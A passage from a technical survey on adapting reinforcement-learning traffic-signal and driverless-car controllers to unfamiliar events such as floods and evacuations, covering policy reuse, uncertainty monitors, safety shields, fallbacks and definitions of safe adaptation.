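A city could also keep several policies and use whichever suits the traffic best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Traffic Signal Control through Model-based Reinforcement Learning and Policy Reuse*, call their version PRLight. Each stored policy comes with a small model that predicts what the detectors will report after the next action. In new traffic, the program compares each model's predictions with what happens and adds up the errors over a period, with recent errors counting for more. It then picks a policy to guide the next period at random, with probability

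p_k = exp(−E_k) / Σ exp(−E_i)

where E_k is the accumulated error of policy k. With errors of 1, 2 and 4, three policies would have chances of about 71%, 26% and 3%. Meanwhile a new policy trains on the resulting experience and joins the pool, and its chance of selection grows as its predictions improve.

The main gain is faster training. In one test on a simulated network in Jinan, the average travel time after three rounds of training was 382 seconds with PRLight and 540 with the best competitor. The final times were nearly equal, at 376 and 375. On a New York network with 196 junctions, PRLight was also ahead after three rounds, but CoLight's final travel time was slightly lower, at 1,044 seconds compared with 1,055. In the Jinan test and a similar one in Hangzhou, PRLight needed five one-hour episodes to settle.

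During those episodes it switched between guides and added a few random actions, which on a real street would be live exploration. The comparison of predictions could instead use records collected while the existing controller runs the signals. This would show which stored model best describes the traffic, but not whether the policy attached to that model would work.

The selection formula has another weakness in unfamiliar events, because only the differences between the errors affect the probabilities. If a flood adds 10 to every error, the three policies still have chances of 71%, 26% and 3%, although none of their models describes the traffic any longer. The stored policies in these tests all came from ordinary traffic with different volumes and turning patterns. In a flood, PRLight would still be most likely to choose the one with the smallest error, however large that error was.

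### Adapting a model of traffic

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Under Observation Mismatch for Traffic Signal Control*, leave the policy out of the adaptation. Their controller has three parts. An adapter turns whatever the local detectors report into a standard description of the junction. A traffic model predicts how that description changes after each possible green. The last part scores the predicted congestion. At every decision, the controller simulates sequences of greens with the traffic model, finds the one with the best score

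score = V(s₁) + γ V(s₂) + γ² V(s₃) + …

and carries out its first step. V(s₁) is the value of the first predicted state, V(s₂) that of the second, and so on. Twenty seconds later it plans again.

The researchers applied the two loops of meta-learning to the traffic model on two road networks, then gave the controller 60 simulated hours to adapt to a third network with different detectors. They measured average travel time in seconds.

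| Network | Junctions | Adaptive planner | MetaLight | Max-pressure | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 16 | 278 | 320 | 303 | 417 |
| Manhattan | 48 | 168 | 290 | 250 | 536 |
| Manhattan | 196 | 539 | 558 | 564 | 723 |

MetaLight was the best of eight learned methods. With the same 60 hours in the target network, the other seven did worse than fixed timing in all three networks. Retraining a policy from scratch during an emergency could therefore produce a controller that does worse than fixed timing.

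Most of the planner's advantage came from its separate parts. In the largest network, a version that mapped detector readings directly to values took 704 seconds, while one that kept the parts but replaced meta-learning with ordinary training took 558. The choice of earlier networks may matter too. In the larger Manhattan network, the planner took 606 seconds when prepared only on the smaller one, which was worse than max-pressure control, and 552 when prepared only on Hangzhou. The 606-second result varied by about 62 seconds across three runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but preparing on a network from the same city evidently didn't guarantee a useful start.

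For a real event, a traffic model has an important advantage over a policy because it can learn from greens that were bad choices. If only two cars instead of five leave a flooded lane during a ten-second green, the model can learn from that record regardless of who chose the green or why. The planner can then estimate the effect of a sequence that nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues trained the adapter from the logs of a fixed-time controller and report results close to those of training by interaction. However, they derived the adapter's target values from the exact position of every car in the simulator, data a city would lack.

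The scoring part is a more serious limit because it rewards low congestion near the stop line. Even with a perfect model of a flood, the planner could send a queue into shallow water if that cleared it fastest. The researchers also note that prediction errors accumulate over the planned sequence and that each junction plans separately, which would make a queue spreading across several junctions hard to handle.

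### An offline start followed by learning in use

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, combine two of the data sources. Their controller first learns from synthetic traffic by copying the reference actions that scored best on an immediate reward. After deployment, it keeps learning from the results of its own decisions. The paper presents the first stage as a stable start for the second, which is probably right, but in the second stage the controller would be exploring live on a real road.

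SIGMA explores even without deliberate random actions because it samples each signal phase from a probability distribution. If its preferred phase has a 90% probability, it picks a different phase in one decision in ten on average. With a decision every 30 seconds, as in the paper's tests on junctions modelled on Kolkata, that is 12 times an hour.

The published results don't show how quickly the controller adapts to an event, because Payra and colleagues measured performance after 2,000 simulated training episodes, when learning had settled. Average waiting time was 78 seconds, compared with 86 for a deep Q-network and 100 for actuated control. Emergency vehicles waited 23 seconds, compared with 30 and 87. The longest waits on each approach, however, were shorter with the deep Q-network.

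SIGMA also accepts typed instructions, which may be more useful in a disaster. A large language model converts an operator's instruction into 16 ones and zeros, one for each movement through the junction, and the policy takes these as input. An operator could ask for priority on every movement leaving by the north road, and the controller's behaviour would change at the next decision without new data or weight updates. If the language model fails, all 16 values stay at zero and the controller relies on ordinary traffic information. Emergency vehicles waited 72 seconds in tests without the emergency objective and 23 seconds with it, so the policy does use the input.

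This approach can handle a change of goal, which more traffic data or a better traffic model cannot, but only if the designers included the new goal in training. SIGMA has an input for favouring a movement but none for closing one, and its eight phases would no longer fit the junction if an evacuation reversed some lanes.

### The time budget

The 2019 controller learned the after-concert traffic in a couple of four-hour episodes, which is longer than the surge lasts. The next table converts each method's training experience into time at a real junction.

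| Method | Experience of the new traffic | Time on a real road |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, 2019 | 2 episodes of 4 hours | 8 hours |
| PRLight | 5 episodes of 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Adaptive planner, full budget | 60 episodes of 1 hour | 2.5 days |
| SIGMA | 2,000 episodes | 83 days, at 1 hour each |

A two-hour surge would be over before even the fastest of these had finished, which rules out learning on the road. In a simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time, the eight hours take about five minutes, so learning there looks easy, provided the simulator already represents the event.

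Preparing that simulator takes time as well. In an unplanned event, the time left for using an adapted policy is

time left = length of event − (noticing + measuring + training + checking)

Suppose a traffic surge lasts 120 minutes. Operators need 10 minutes to notice it, 30 to measure the new flows and set up the simulation, and 20 to check the new policy against the old one. MetaLight adapts in 2 minutes, so the new policy can run for the last 58 minutes of the surge. Training from scratch takes 2 hours, so the policy would be ready an hour after the surge ends. Fast adaptation therefore helps when the simulator needs only new traffic counts. If engineers need six hours to find out how deep floodwater is and program its effects, a three-hour flood will end before training can start, whether training takes 2 minutes or 2 hours.

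The date of a concert is known in advance, so the city can train and test a policy in the preceding weeks and load it that evening. This takes no more work than adapting during the event and leaves time to find mistakes. Adapting under time pressure is worth the risks only for events that nobody could prepare for, which are also the events least likely to have a realistic simulator.

### Adapting a car while it drives

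A driving controller has far less time to retrain than a traffic-signal controller. At 40 mph, the speed limit on the San Antonio road, a car covers 60 metres in under three and a half seconds. If it first detects deep water at that distance, it can't collect flood data and train on them before it has to brake.

Test-time adaptation is meant to work within such limits by updating a system during use, without rewards or human labels. One possible signal is prediction error. The system predicts where the surrounding vehicles will be in two seconds, compares this with where they went, and corrects its predictor. Collecting these data requires no experiment, since the other vehicles would have moved anyway. But the car's planner then acts on the changed predictions, so the car may drive in ways nobody has tested. In a flood, the most informative errors would also come late, after the car ahead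 has begun to float.

An update can also use the planner's own confidence as a training signal, by raising the probability of the plan it already rates highest. This may help if the right plan is narrowly ahead of several similar ones. It does harm if the vehicle should stop but the planner gives 70% to slowing down and continuing through the water and 30% to stopping, because the update then makes continuing more likely.

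A safer approach is for one car to send its record of the flood to the developer, who reproduces the scene in a simulator, fine-tunes the policy there and tests it before updating the fleet. Fine-tuning can be short, as it was for the simulated cars that relearned 13 altered scenes in 15 minutes, but the developer would also have to test the policy on other floods.

### Staying close to the prior policy

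A common safeguard is to limit how far an adapted policy can move from the prior policy. This is sensible because the prior has a record of acceptable behaviour, and a large change could destroy skills that took years of simulated experience to learn. Taschin and colleagues found that extra updates damaged the policy, which supports using this limit.

A standard method subtracts a penalty for distance from the expected return. In each state, the new policy π maximises

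average Q under π − β D(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the prior policy, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, and β, no longer a learning rate, now sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is to multiply each of the prior's probabilities by a factor that depends on the action's value, then rescale them to add up to one:

π(a | s) is proportional to π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

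Suppose a prior policy behaves like the car in San Antonio. At floodwater, it slows down and proceeds 99.9% of the time and stops 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that fine-tuning has learned the correct values, −6 for proceeding and −1 for stopping. With β at 1, the odds of stopping rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, but the new policy still stops only 13% of the time. With β at 2, it stops about 1% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 96%. If the prior policy never stopped, the new policy would never stop either, at any β above zero, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor gives zero.

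Here the adaptation data were perfect, and the safeguard caused the car to keep driving into the water. A weaker penalty would fix this case but give less protection wherever the learned values are wrong, and the two situations are hard to tell apart during an unfamiliar event.

Developers often limit the average distance over all states instead, which has the opposite weakness. Raising the chance of stopping at the water's edge from 0.1% to 96% gives a divergence of about 6.4 there, but if floodwater appears in one of every 10,000 moments of driving, the average rises by only 0.0006. A limit on the average would barely restrict this improvement, but it would also do little to prevent fine-tuning on dry roads from turning a policy that stops at floods into one that drives through them.

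Distance from the prior policy measures how much behaviour has changed. The safety of the new behaviour also depends on how safe the prior was in the same situation. In a concert crowd, a policy close to a good everyday controller is probably tolerable. At a flooded road, developers need a different starting point for deciding whether to proceed, perhaps an expert's demonstrations or a hand-written rule to stop.

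An older evacuation study found a similar limit to reusing earlier solutions. *Real Time City Evacuation Planning using Transfer Learning* (Pandey, 2018) used evolutionary search, which makes small changes to a population of plans and keeps those that save the most people in simulation. As a simulated disaster unfolded, the program searched again, starting from either its earlier plans or random ones. Starting from the earlier plans usually gave better results, but random plans did better when the safe area moved from one corner of the city to another, because the earlier plans led people the wrong way.

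Pandey also found that a varied set of old plans was a better starting point than a uniform one. After the short route to safety closed, the varied set still included a plan that used the longer route. For learned controllers, this suggests keeping several different policies, including some that don't perform best on ordinary days.

### Forgetting and the return to normal

Fine-tuning can also erase what the existing policy learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights in all conditions, so an update that corrects its estimates for wet roads also changes those for dry roads.

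Suppose one weight estimates how many cars a ten-second green releases, which is 5 on a dry road and 2 in a flood. If each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to the observed figure, 20 updates on flood data lower it from 5 to about 2.4. When the water drains, the weight is still 2.4, so the controller may hold greens for twice as long as the queues need until about 20 more updates have undone the change. If the policy were frozen after the flood updates, the error would remain indefinitely.

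Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning reduces forgetting but, as with the concert crowd, produces a compromise (here about 3.5 cars) unless an input indicates which condition applies. Without such an input, the simplest protection against forgetting is to fine-tune a copy of the prior policy and keep the original unchanged. PRLight likewise keeps its stored policies fixed while the new one learns.

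The operator then has to decide when to switch back. It is better to check that the changed condition has returned to its old range than to rely on the end of the rain or the official end of an evacuation, because water can stay on the road for hours and lanes may still be reversed. On the flooded approach, engineers could require an average of at least 4.5 cars per green over ten minutes, and confirmation that the water has gone and the detectors work. The threshold for returning should be stricter than the one for leaving, so that the controller doesn't flip between policies. For example, if the adapted policy took over when the average fell below 3, it would stay in use when the average had recovered only to 3.5.

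Even then, the event may leave queues far longer than any in the prior policy's training. Actuated control can clear them first, since its fixed rules don't depend on training. If the flood has weakened a bridge that will stay closed for months, traffic won't soon return to its old patterns. The city then has time to retrain a policy properly on the new road layout, using a simulation that includes both ordinary days and the closed bridge.

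## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and restricting the controller

A city can switch to an adapted policy, or back to the old one, only after someone notices that conditions have changed. A car approaching floodwater has a few seconds to detect it. Developers can add a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when conditions appear unfamiliar. They can also restrict the policy's actions so that some errors are impossible even if the monitor fails to raise an alarm.

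### Signs of unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can measure how unlikely the current input is. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds scenes less accurately when they differ from its training images, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene. The researchers tested SelfOracle by adding darkness, rain and snow to a driving simulator, and report a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

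However, how unlikely an image is doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the situation is. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that FCDD, another image-based detector, treats every frame separately and so can't recognise a hazard that develops over time, such as a drifting vehicle. Similarly, ten waiting cars are an ordinary input for a signal controller, even if deep water covers the road beyond the stop line.

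Comparing predictions with results, as Danesh and Fern do, can reveal the water because fewer cars than predicted cross on each green, but only after the controller has sent cars into the water.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, can give an earlier warning. The networks' answers are usually similar where training data were plentiful and tend to diverge where data were scarce. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, keeps dropout on after training, runs a single network several times on the same input and measures how much the results vary.

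### Robust imitative planning

The founding study of this approach in driving is by Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, robust imitative planning, uses an ensemble of networks that learned from recordings of an expert driver. For a scene x and a possible path y, network k gives the score log q_k(y | x), which is higher the more likely an expert would be to drive that way. The networks' disagreement about a path is the variance of their scores:

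u(y) = variance over k of log q_k(y | x)

The planner judges each path by its lowest score from any network, and chooses the path for which that score is highest:

best path = argmax over y of [min over k of log q_k(y | x)]

(The full version also favours paths that end near the destination.) The invented scores below show how this works at a roundabout when the networks have never trained on one.

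| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 |
| Into the oncoming lane | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| Round the curve | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 |

Network 1 alone would drive over the island, and network 2 alone would drive into the oncoming lane. The worst-case rule picks the curve, which no network gives a bad score. The variance is 12.7 for the path over the island and 0.2 for the curve.

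Filos and colleagues trained their networks in one CARLA town and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks that include features the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached the destination without breaking a rule or crashing.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, best score | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
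| Ensemble, average score | 84 | 97.5 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87 | 87.5 | 42 | 63 |

On turns and roundabouts, trusting the ensemble's most optimistic network was worse than using a single network, so the gain came from using the ensemble cautiously. The 97.5% figure the paper highlights is 39 of 40 drives on four hills. On roundabouts, even the best version failed in 29 of 50 drives. In the busy town, a rival planner given the exact position of every road user did about as well as the ensemble.

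The researchers also recorded each method's uncertainty four seconds before 50 crashes. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's score for its own path was not. At 40 mph, a car travels about 72 metres in four seconds.

In an adaptive version, AdaRIP, the car asks an expert for a path when the variance exceeds a threshold. It follows that path and uses it to update the networks. On the hardest tasks, success rates rose as the expert gave more demonstrations. The car doesn't have to experiment when it is most uncertain, because the expert chooses the action. But the expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which responds immediately. A person needs time to understand the scene, and during the San Francisco blackout Waymo's staff could not keep up with the requests. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP learns inefficiently from its demonstrations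 and is prone to catastrophic forgetting.

### What later studies changed

Robust imitative planning became a standard baseline for later work, including *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022). *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested the warning signal separately from the planner, using more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures. Darkness and snow caused some of the failures, and faults deliberately introduced into the networks caused others. Ensembles and dropout predicted most failures several seconds ahead and caught 6% to 15% more of them than SelfOracle and another earlier method. Ensembles did this without false alarms, but the car only had to stay in its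 lane.

Results from denser traffic are less clear-cut. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, measured dropout uncertainty for 113,000 simulated road users on Waymo maps held back from training. Among the least certain tenth, 14.96% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.01% of the most certain tenth. Uncertainty therefore ranks situations well, but it would make a poor alarm, because an alarm for the least certain tenth would be false 85% of the time. It would also miss more than half of the failures, since the paper's overall rates for the three kinds of failure add up to about 3.6%, assuming that few road users failed in more than one way.

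Marvi and colleagues mainly use uncertainty to improve training. Half of the simulated drivers receive extra reward for making their neighbours' networks less certain, so they create situations that the policy handles badly, and the policy learns from them. On nuPlan scenes, the policy then succeeded 99.12% of the time, compared with 97.97% after ordinary self-play. The method finds difficult interactions between drivers, but it can't produce conditions that the simulator doesn't model, such as flooding.

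*Mimir* (2025) criticises ensembles because developers must train and run several models. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reduces this computation by letting the members share most of one network. It also measures uncertainty due to chance separately from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Expert advice can't remove uncertainty due to chance, such as whether a particular pedestrian will step out.

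A newer option is to detect anomalies with a vision-language model, which describes images in words. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), the best such model detected 90.8% of anomalous driving scenes.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose a monitor checks a junction every ten seconds. It raises an alarm in 90% of checks during an unfamiliar event and in 1% of checks at other times, which gives about 86 false alarms a day. If one check in 10,000 falls within an unfamiliar event, the probability that an alarm is correct is

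(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

A second alarm in a row raises this to about 45% if the errors are independent. They often are not, because a single broken detector can trigger every check for hours.

How sure the operator needs to be depends on what the fallback costs. Let p be the probability of an unfamiliar event, G the travel time that the fallback saves in such an event, and C the travel time that it adds on an ordinary day. Switching is worthwhile if

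p G > (1 − p) C

In the 2019 simulations by Rodrigues and Azevedo, replacing the learned policy with actuated control would have added 99 seconds per trip on an ordinary morning. With lanes blocked, a policy that had not trained on blockages took almost 600 seconds in extreme cases, about 280 more than actuated control. With these figures, switching to actuated control reduces expected delay only if p exceeds 26%, so the operator should wait for the second alarm. In the earlier example of the car at the edge of floodwater, the threshold was 0.1%, so the car should stop at the first alarm, even though about 99% of such stops would be unnecessary.

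Adjusting the threshold can't fix an ensemble whose members disagree about the wrong inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) finds that ensembles with too little disagreement miss unfamiliar inputs, while those with too much also disagree about familiar ones.

The most dangerous errors are those that every network makes. Three traffic models trained only on dry roads might predict that 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 cars will cross in the next green. If water on the road lets only two cross, all three predictions are badly wrong but barely differ. Training the models from different starting weights doesn't make up for the missing wet-road data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement among large image-recognition networks was not a useful sign of novelty, although ensembles still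 detected novel images better than single networks did. According to *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a vehicle hidden from view may also cause no disagreement if what the sensors can detect is easy to predict.

Worst-case planning does not protect against an error that all the networks share. If every network scores slowing down and continuing through floodwater above stopping, planning with the most pessimistic network will still favor continuing over stopping.

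Checking whether the car has recognised what is in front of it is not enough. In tests described in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensors, surroundings, processing delays and model outputs, as well as checking for unfamiliar inputs.

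### Limits built into traffic signals

Some restrictions don't depend on detecting unfamiliar conditions. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) limits the learner to phases of compatible movements and uses an action mask to remove any phase that cannot properly follow the current one. *Towards adaptive traffic signal control through foundation models and reinforcement learning* (Klein, Müller and Redeker, 2025) includes a safety mechanism based on traffic regulations in a controller for many types of junction.

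Timing limits work the same way. The US Federal Highway Administration describes minimum green as a normally fixed setting of actuated signals. With a minimum green of 10 seconds and a yellow of 3, if a policy selects a new phase 4 seconds into the current green, that phase can't turn green for another 9 seconds.

A conflict monitor guards against faults in the controller itself, and a learned policy can't bypass it. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), an American regional council's introduction to signals, describes the monitor as separate hardware that overrides the controller if it detects an unsafe condition. *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), says the signals should then flash red in every direction.

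The protection has drawbacks and gaps. According to Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base*, the junction keeps flashing until a technician can fix the problem. If a storm left fifty junctions flashing and five technicians needed an hour for each, they would finish the last repair after ten hours. The county also mentions that strong winds sometimes turn a signal head until drivers on the wrong road can see it. The monitor would not detect this because there would be no electrical fault. Its list of compatible movements would also be out of date during an evacuation with reversed lanes.

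### Shields and braking distances

Cars have no fixed list of safe actions, so their filters must predict what each action will do. A shield is a filter that blocks any action its model predicts could lead to harm. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) mentions two systems, SafetyNet and InterFuser, that use hand-written rules for this purpose.

Other filters calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle might reach within a given time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) checks whether a backup controller could take over after the proposed action, avoid every unsafe state, and reach a state where it can remain safe. For a car, the backup might brake and park on the shoulder. The paper proves that this check works with high probability if the model's margins of error are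 right and the vehicle's motion doesn't change abruptly. A car that begins to slide on water may violate both conditions.

Braking shows how much depends on the model. Ignoring reaction time, the distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / (2 μ g)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, the distance is about 23 metres with friction of 0.7 and 47 metres with friction of 0.35. These values stand for a dry road and a wet one.

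Suppose a stationary car is 30 metres ahead. A filter set for the dry road permits 40 mph, because the controlled car could stop with 7 metres to spare. On the wet road it would hit the stationary one at about 24 mph, even though the filter's arithmetic was correct and the policy stayed within the filter's limits.

The developer could set the filter for the wet road at all times. With a gap of 23 metres, the car could then drive no faster than 28 mph, even in dry weather. At a friction coefficient μ of 0.1, as on ice, the car would need 163 metres to stop from 40 mph. No setting of μ accounts for a current that can carry the car away.

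Shields can also allow for uncertainty about their own models. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that most shields assume knowledge of the dynamics that affect safety, a condition "seldom met in practice". Their shield learns a range of possible probabilities from data and uses the worst one. In simplified form, the risk in state s is

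risk(s) = min over a of [max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) risk(s′)]

where P covers every set of probabilities within the range, and risk is 1 in an unsafe state. If the data put the chance of a collision at 5%, with a range of 3% to 8%, and the limit is 6%, a shield that relies on the single estimate allows the action and theirs blocks it. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement.

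However, a range learned from dry roads may not include flood conditions, no matter how much dry-road data the developer collects. The guarantees for offline learning have the same limitation.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a more promising shield, which infers hidden changes in the dynamics during use. It reduced safety violations in unfamiliar simulated conditions, but it needs earlier data to learn how conditions can vary. A car using such a shield might also detect a slippery road only when it brakes. Until then, a wrong model can cause harm, because a mismatch between model and reality can make a filter correct an action in the wrong direction (*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, 2026).

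Designers must also decide what replaces a blocked action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly choose a safe action at random or switch to a fixed controller. Their shield simulates the safe options and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, but they tested it only in small grid worlds.

### A multimodal model that revises the policy's choices

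*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that can overrule a learned traffic-signal policy. The policy stays unchanged and proposes a phase. A vision-language model describes the camera images from each approach, and the language model summarises the detector readings. The language model receives both descriptions, the proposed phase, the traffic rules and a list of available phases, and either keeps the proposal or replaces it. If it repeatedly gives an invalid answer, the signals follow the original policy.

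Pang and colleagues tested this in simulations of a four-way junction in Hong Kong and a T-junction in Massy, France. The policy had trained only on routine traffic. The table gives average waiting times in seconds.

| Test | Emergency vehicles, policy alone | Emergency vehicles, ReasonLight | Other vehicles, policy alone | Other vehicles, ReasonLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 13.22 | 1.50 | 11.51 | 12.73 |
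| Massy | 12.27 | 2.53 | 10.77 | 12.93 |
| Hong Kong, one approach blocked for 50 seconds | 29.59 | 6.13 | 20.51 | 16.67 |

Emergency vehicles waited 88.7% less in Hong Kong and 79.4% less in Massy, while other vehicles waited 11% and 20% longer. In the blocked-approach test, the policy could detect the growing queue but not the barrier, so it could waste green time on cars that were unable to move. The cameras provided information about the barrier, and waiting times fell for everyone.

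The improvement is large partly because the starting point was weak. UniTSA, another learned controller with no cameras, kept emergency vehicles waiting for only 5.17 seconds in Hong Kong. The comparison also didn't include a simple rule that gives a green light to any detected ambulance.

The paper calls the method zero-shot, meaning that it handles new events without training on them. The events were new to the signal policy, but the language model's instructions already covered both situations in the tests, with guidelines such as serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements. Without these guidelines and a set of reasoning steps, emergency vehicles in Hong Kong waited 11.33 seconds, not much less than under the signal policy alone.

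ReasonLight is better described as a second controller than as adaptation, because it involves no retraining, fine-tuning or live exploration. Nobody has tested it on a real road. A validity check restricts it to a list of available phases, which prevents it from giving green to conflicting streams, but the check can't detect a wrong choice from that list. If the vision model mistook a parked ambulance for an approaching one, the signals could hold a useless green while other queues grew.

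Each decision takes about four seconds, which is acceptable for a signal with ten-second greens but far too slow for a car about to enter water. Before using such a system, a city would need to test it as thoroughly as a new policy, including on ordinary days and with rain obscuring the cameras.

### Fallbacks in the four test events

A monitor is useful only if a better fallback can take over from the controller. The entries below are inferences about what each fallback would do in the four test events. The first fallback applies to signals, the second to any junction, and the others to driverless cars.

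| Fallback | Concert crowd | Citywide blackout | Flooded road | Evacuation with reversed lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | Predictable, but too little green for the crowd unless engineers prepared a plan | Impossible at dark signals | Continues to send cars towards the water | Phases no longer fit the lanes |
| Police control | Works well at a few junctions | Too few officers | Can close the road | Can direct cars against the arrows, but needs coordination |
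| Remote help | Rarely necessary | Too many requests at once | Staff must judge depth from images | Many requests, and maps may be wrong |
| Stopping | Adds to the queue | Can block junctions | Avoids the water but may block the way out | Blocks people who are leaving |
| Withdrawal from service | Passengers lose transport home | Fewer obstacles, but cars must cross dark junctions to leave | Works if it happens before the flood | Fewer obstacles, but some people lose their transport |

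Fixed timing removes the learned policy's unpredictable choices and preserves every safe gap between conflicting streams, but it can still produce gridlock. Suppose four one-way roads form a ring around a city block, and all four are full. If the first car on each road needs to enter the next road in the ring, none of them can move until another does. The traffic stays stuck even if every junction gives green to a permitted phase and times its yellows correctly. A conflict monitor won't intervene, because no two conflicting streams have green.

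Engineers can reduce this risk with a rule that holds traffic back when the next road is full. The rule needs detectors near the end of the junction's exit. It also moves the queue to the road behind, which is worthwhile on an ordinary evening but could leave drivers waiting in rising water during a flood.

In a 2003 edition of its national manual, FHWA told road agencies to plan for signal failures with flashing lights, manual control or officers directing traffic. Officers can see floodwater, but a city with 200 junctions with dark signals and 60 available officers has to leave 140 junctions without an officer.

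A car can stop more safely if it has already found a suitable place. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses slow vision-language models during normal operation to find possible refuges, such as an empty road shoulder, and to list likely dangers. When an alarm sounds, a fast planner can use this information immediately. On written descriptions of driving scenes, the best version of FORTRESS distinguished safe situations from unsafe ones with 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, compared with 86% for the best language model questioned on the spot. The researchers tested the full system in simulation and on a small drone. FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, so it can't help if the monitor misses a danger such as a flood.

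Withdrawing the cars avoids the need for a refuge, but only if they leave early enough, and some of Waymo's cars did not in San Francisco's November storm. If an evacuation used reversed lanes, the operator would have to clear its cars from the affected roads before the lanes changed direction, and the city would need buses for the people who had expected to leave in those cars.

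## When an adapted policy can be called safe

A fallback gets a city or a company through one event, but to do better next time, the city or company has to change the policy and put the new version on the road. Waymo did this in June 2026, after its cars drove into closed construction zones on motorways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymo cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo took its cars off motorways and wrote software that recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed motorway driving nine days later.

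In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California, barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November and announced the order on the 17th. The DMV noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective action.

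Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Nobody has published how many construction zones the cars handled correctly, so the June software may still have been a large improvement. But it let cars drive into an active work site. Whether the adaptation was safe depends on how "safe" is defined.

### Four meanings of "safe adaptation"

An engineer who calls an adaptation safe could mean any of these things:

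- Safe learning: the controller took no dangerous action while it was learning.
- No worse: the adapted policy does at least as well as the one it replaced.
- Within limits: the harm it causes stays below a level that someone set beforehand.
- Shown: people outside the organisation can check the evidence for the claim.

Let J(π) be the performance of a policy π in the event, and C(π) its expected harm. If π₀ is the prior policy and π₁ the adapted one, "no worse" means

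J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀)

and "within limits" means

C(π₁) ≤ d

where d is the agreed maximum. Safe learning is a condition on whatever ran on the road before π₁ was ready, so it puts no restriction on J(π₁) or C(π₁).

A policy can be no worse than the one it replaces and still be outside the city's safety limits. Suppose a signal controller sends twelve cars an hour towards floodwater and an adapted version sends five. The adapted version is no worse, but it is outside the limits if the city allows none. The high-confidence guarantees of offline learning don't rule this out, because they only compare the new policy with the old one. A policy can also stay within the limits and be worse than the old one. If the city's only limit is that no car enters the water, a controller could meet it by holding every approach at red for an hour.

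Avoiding live exploration is the surest way to make learning safe, but supervision and low speeds can also do it. Kendall and colleagues' car experimented on a private road at walking or cycling speed, with a safety driver ready to take over.

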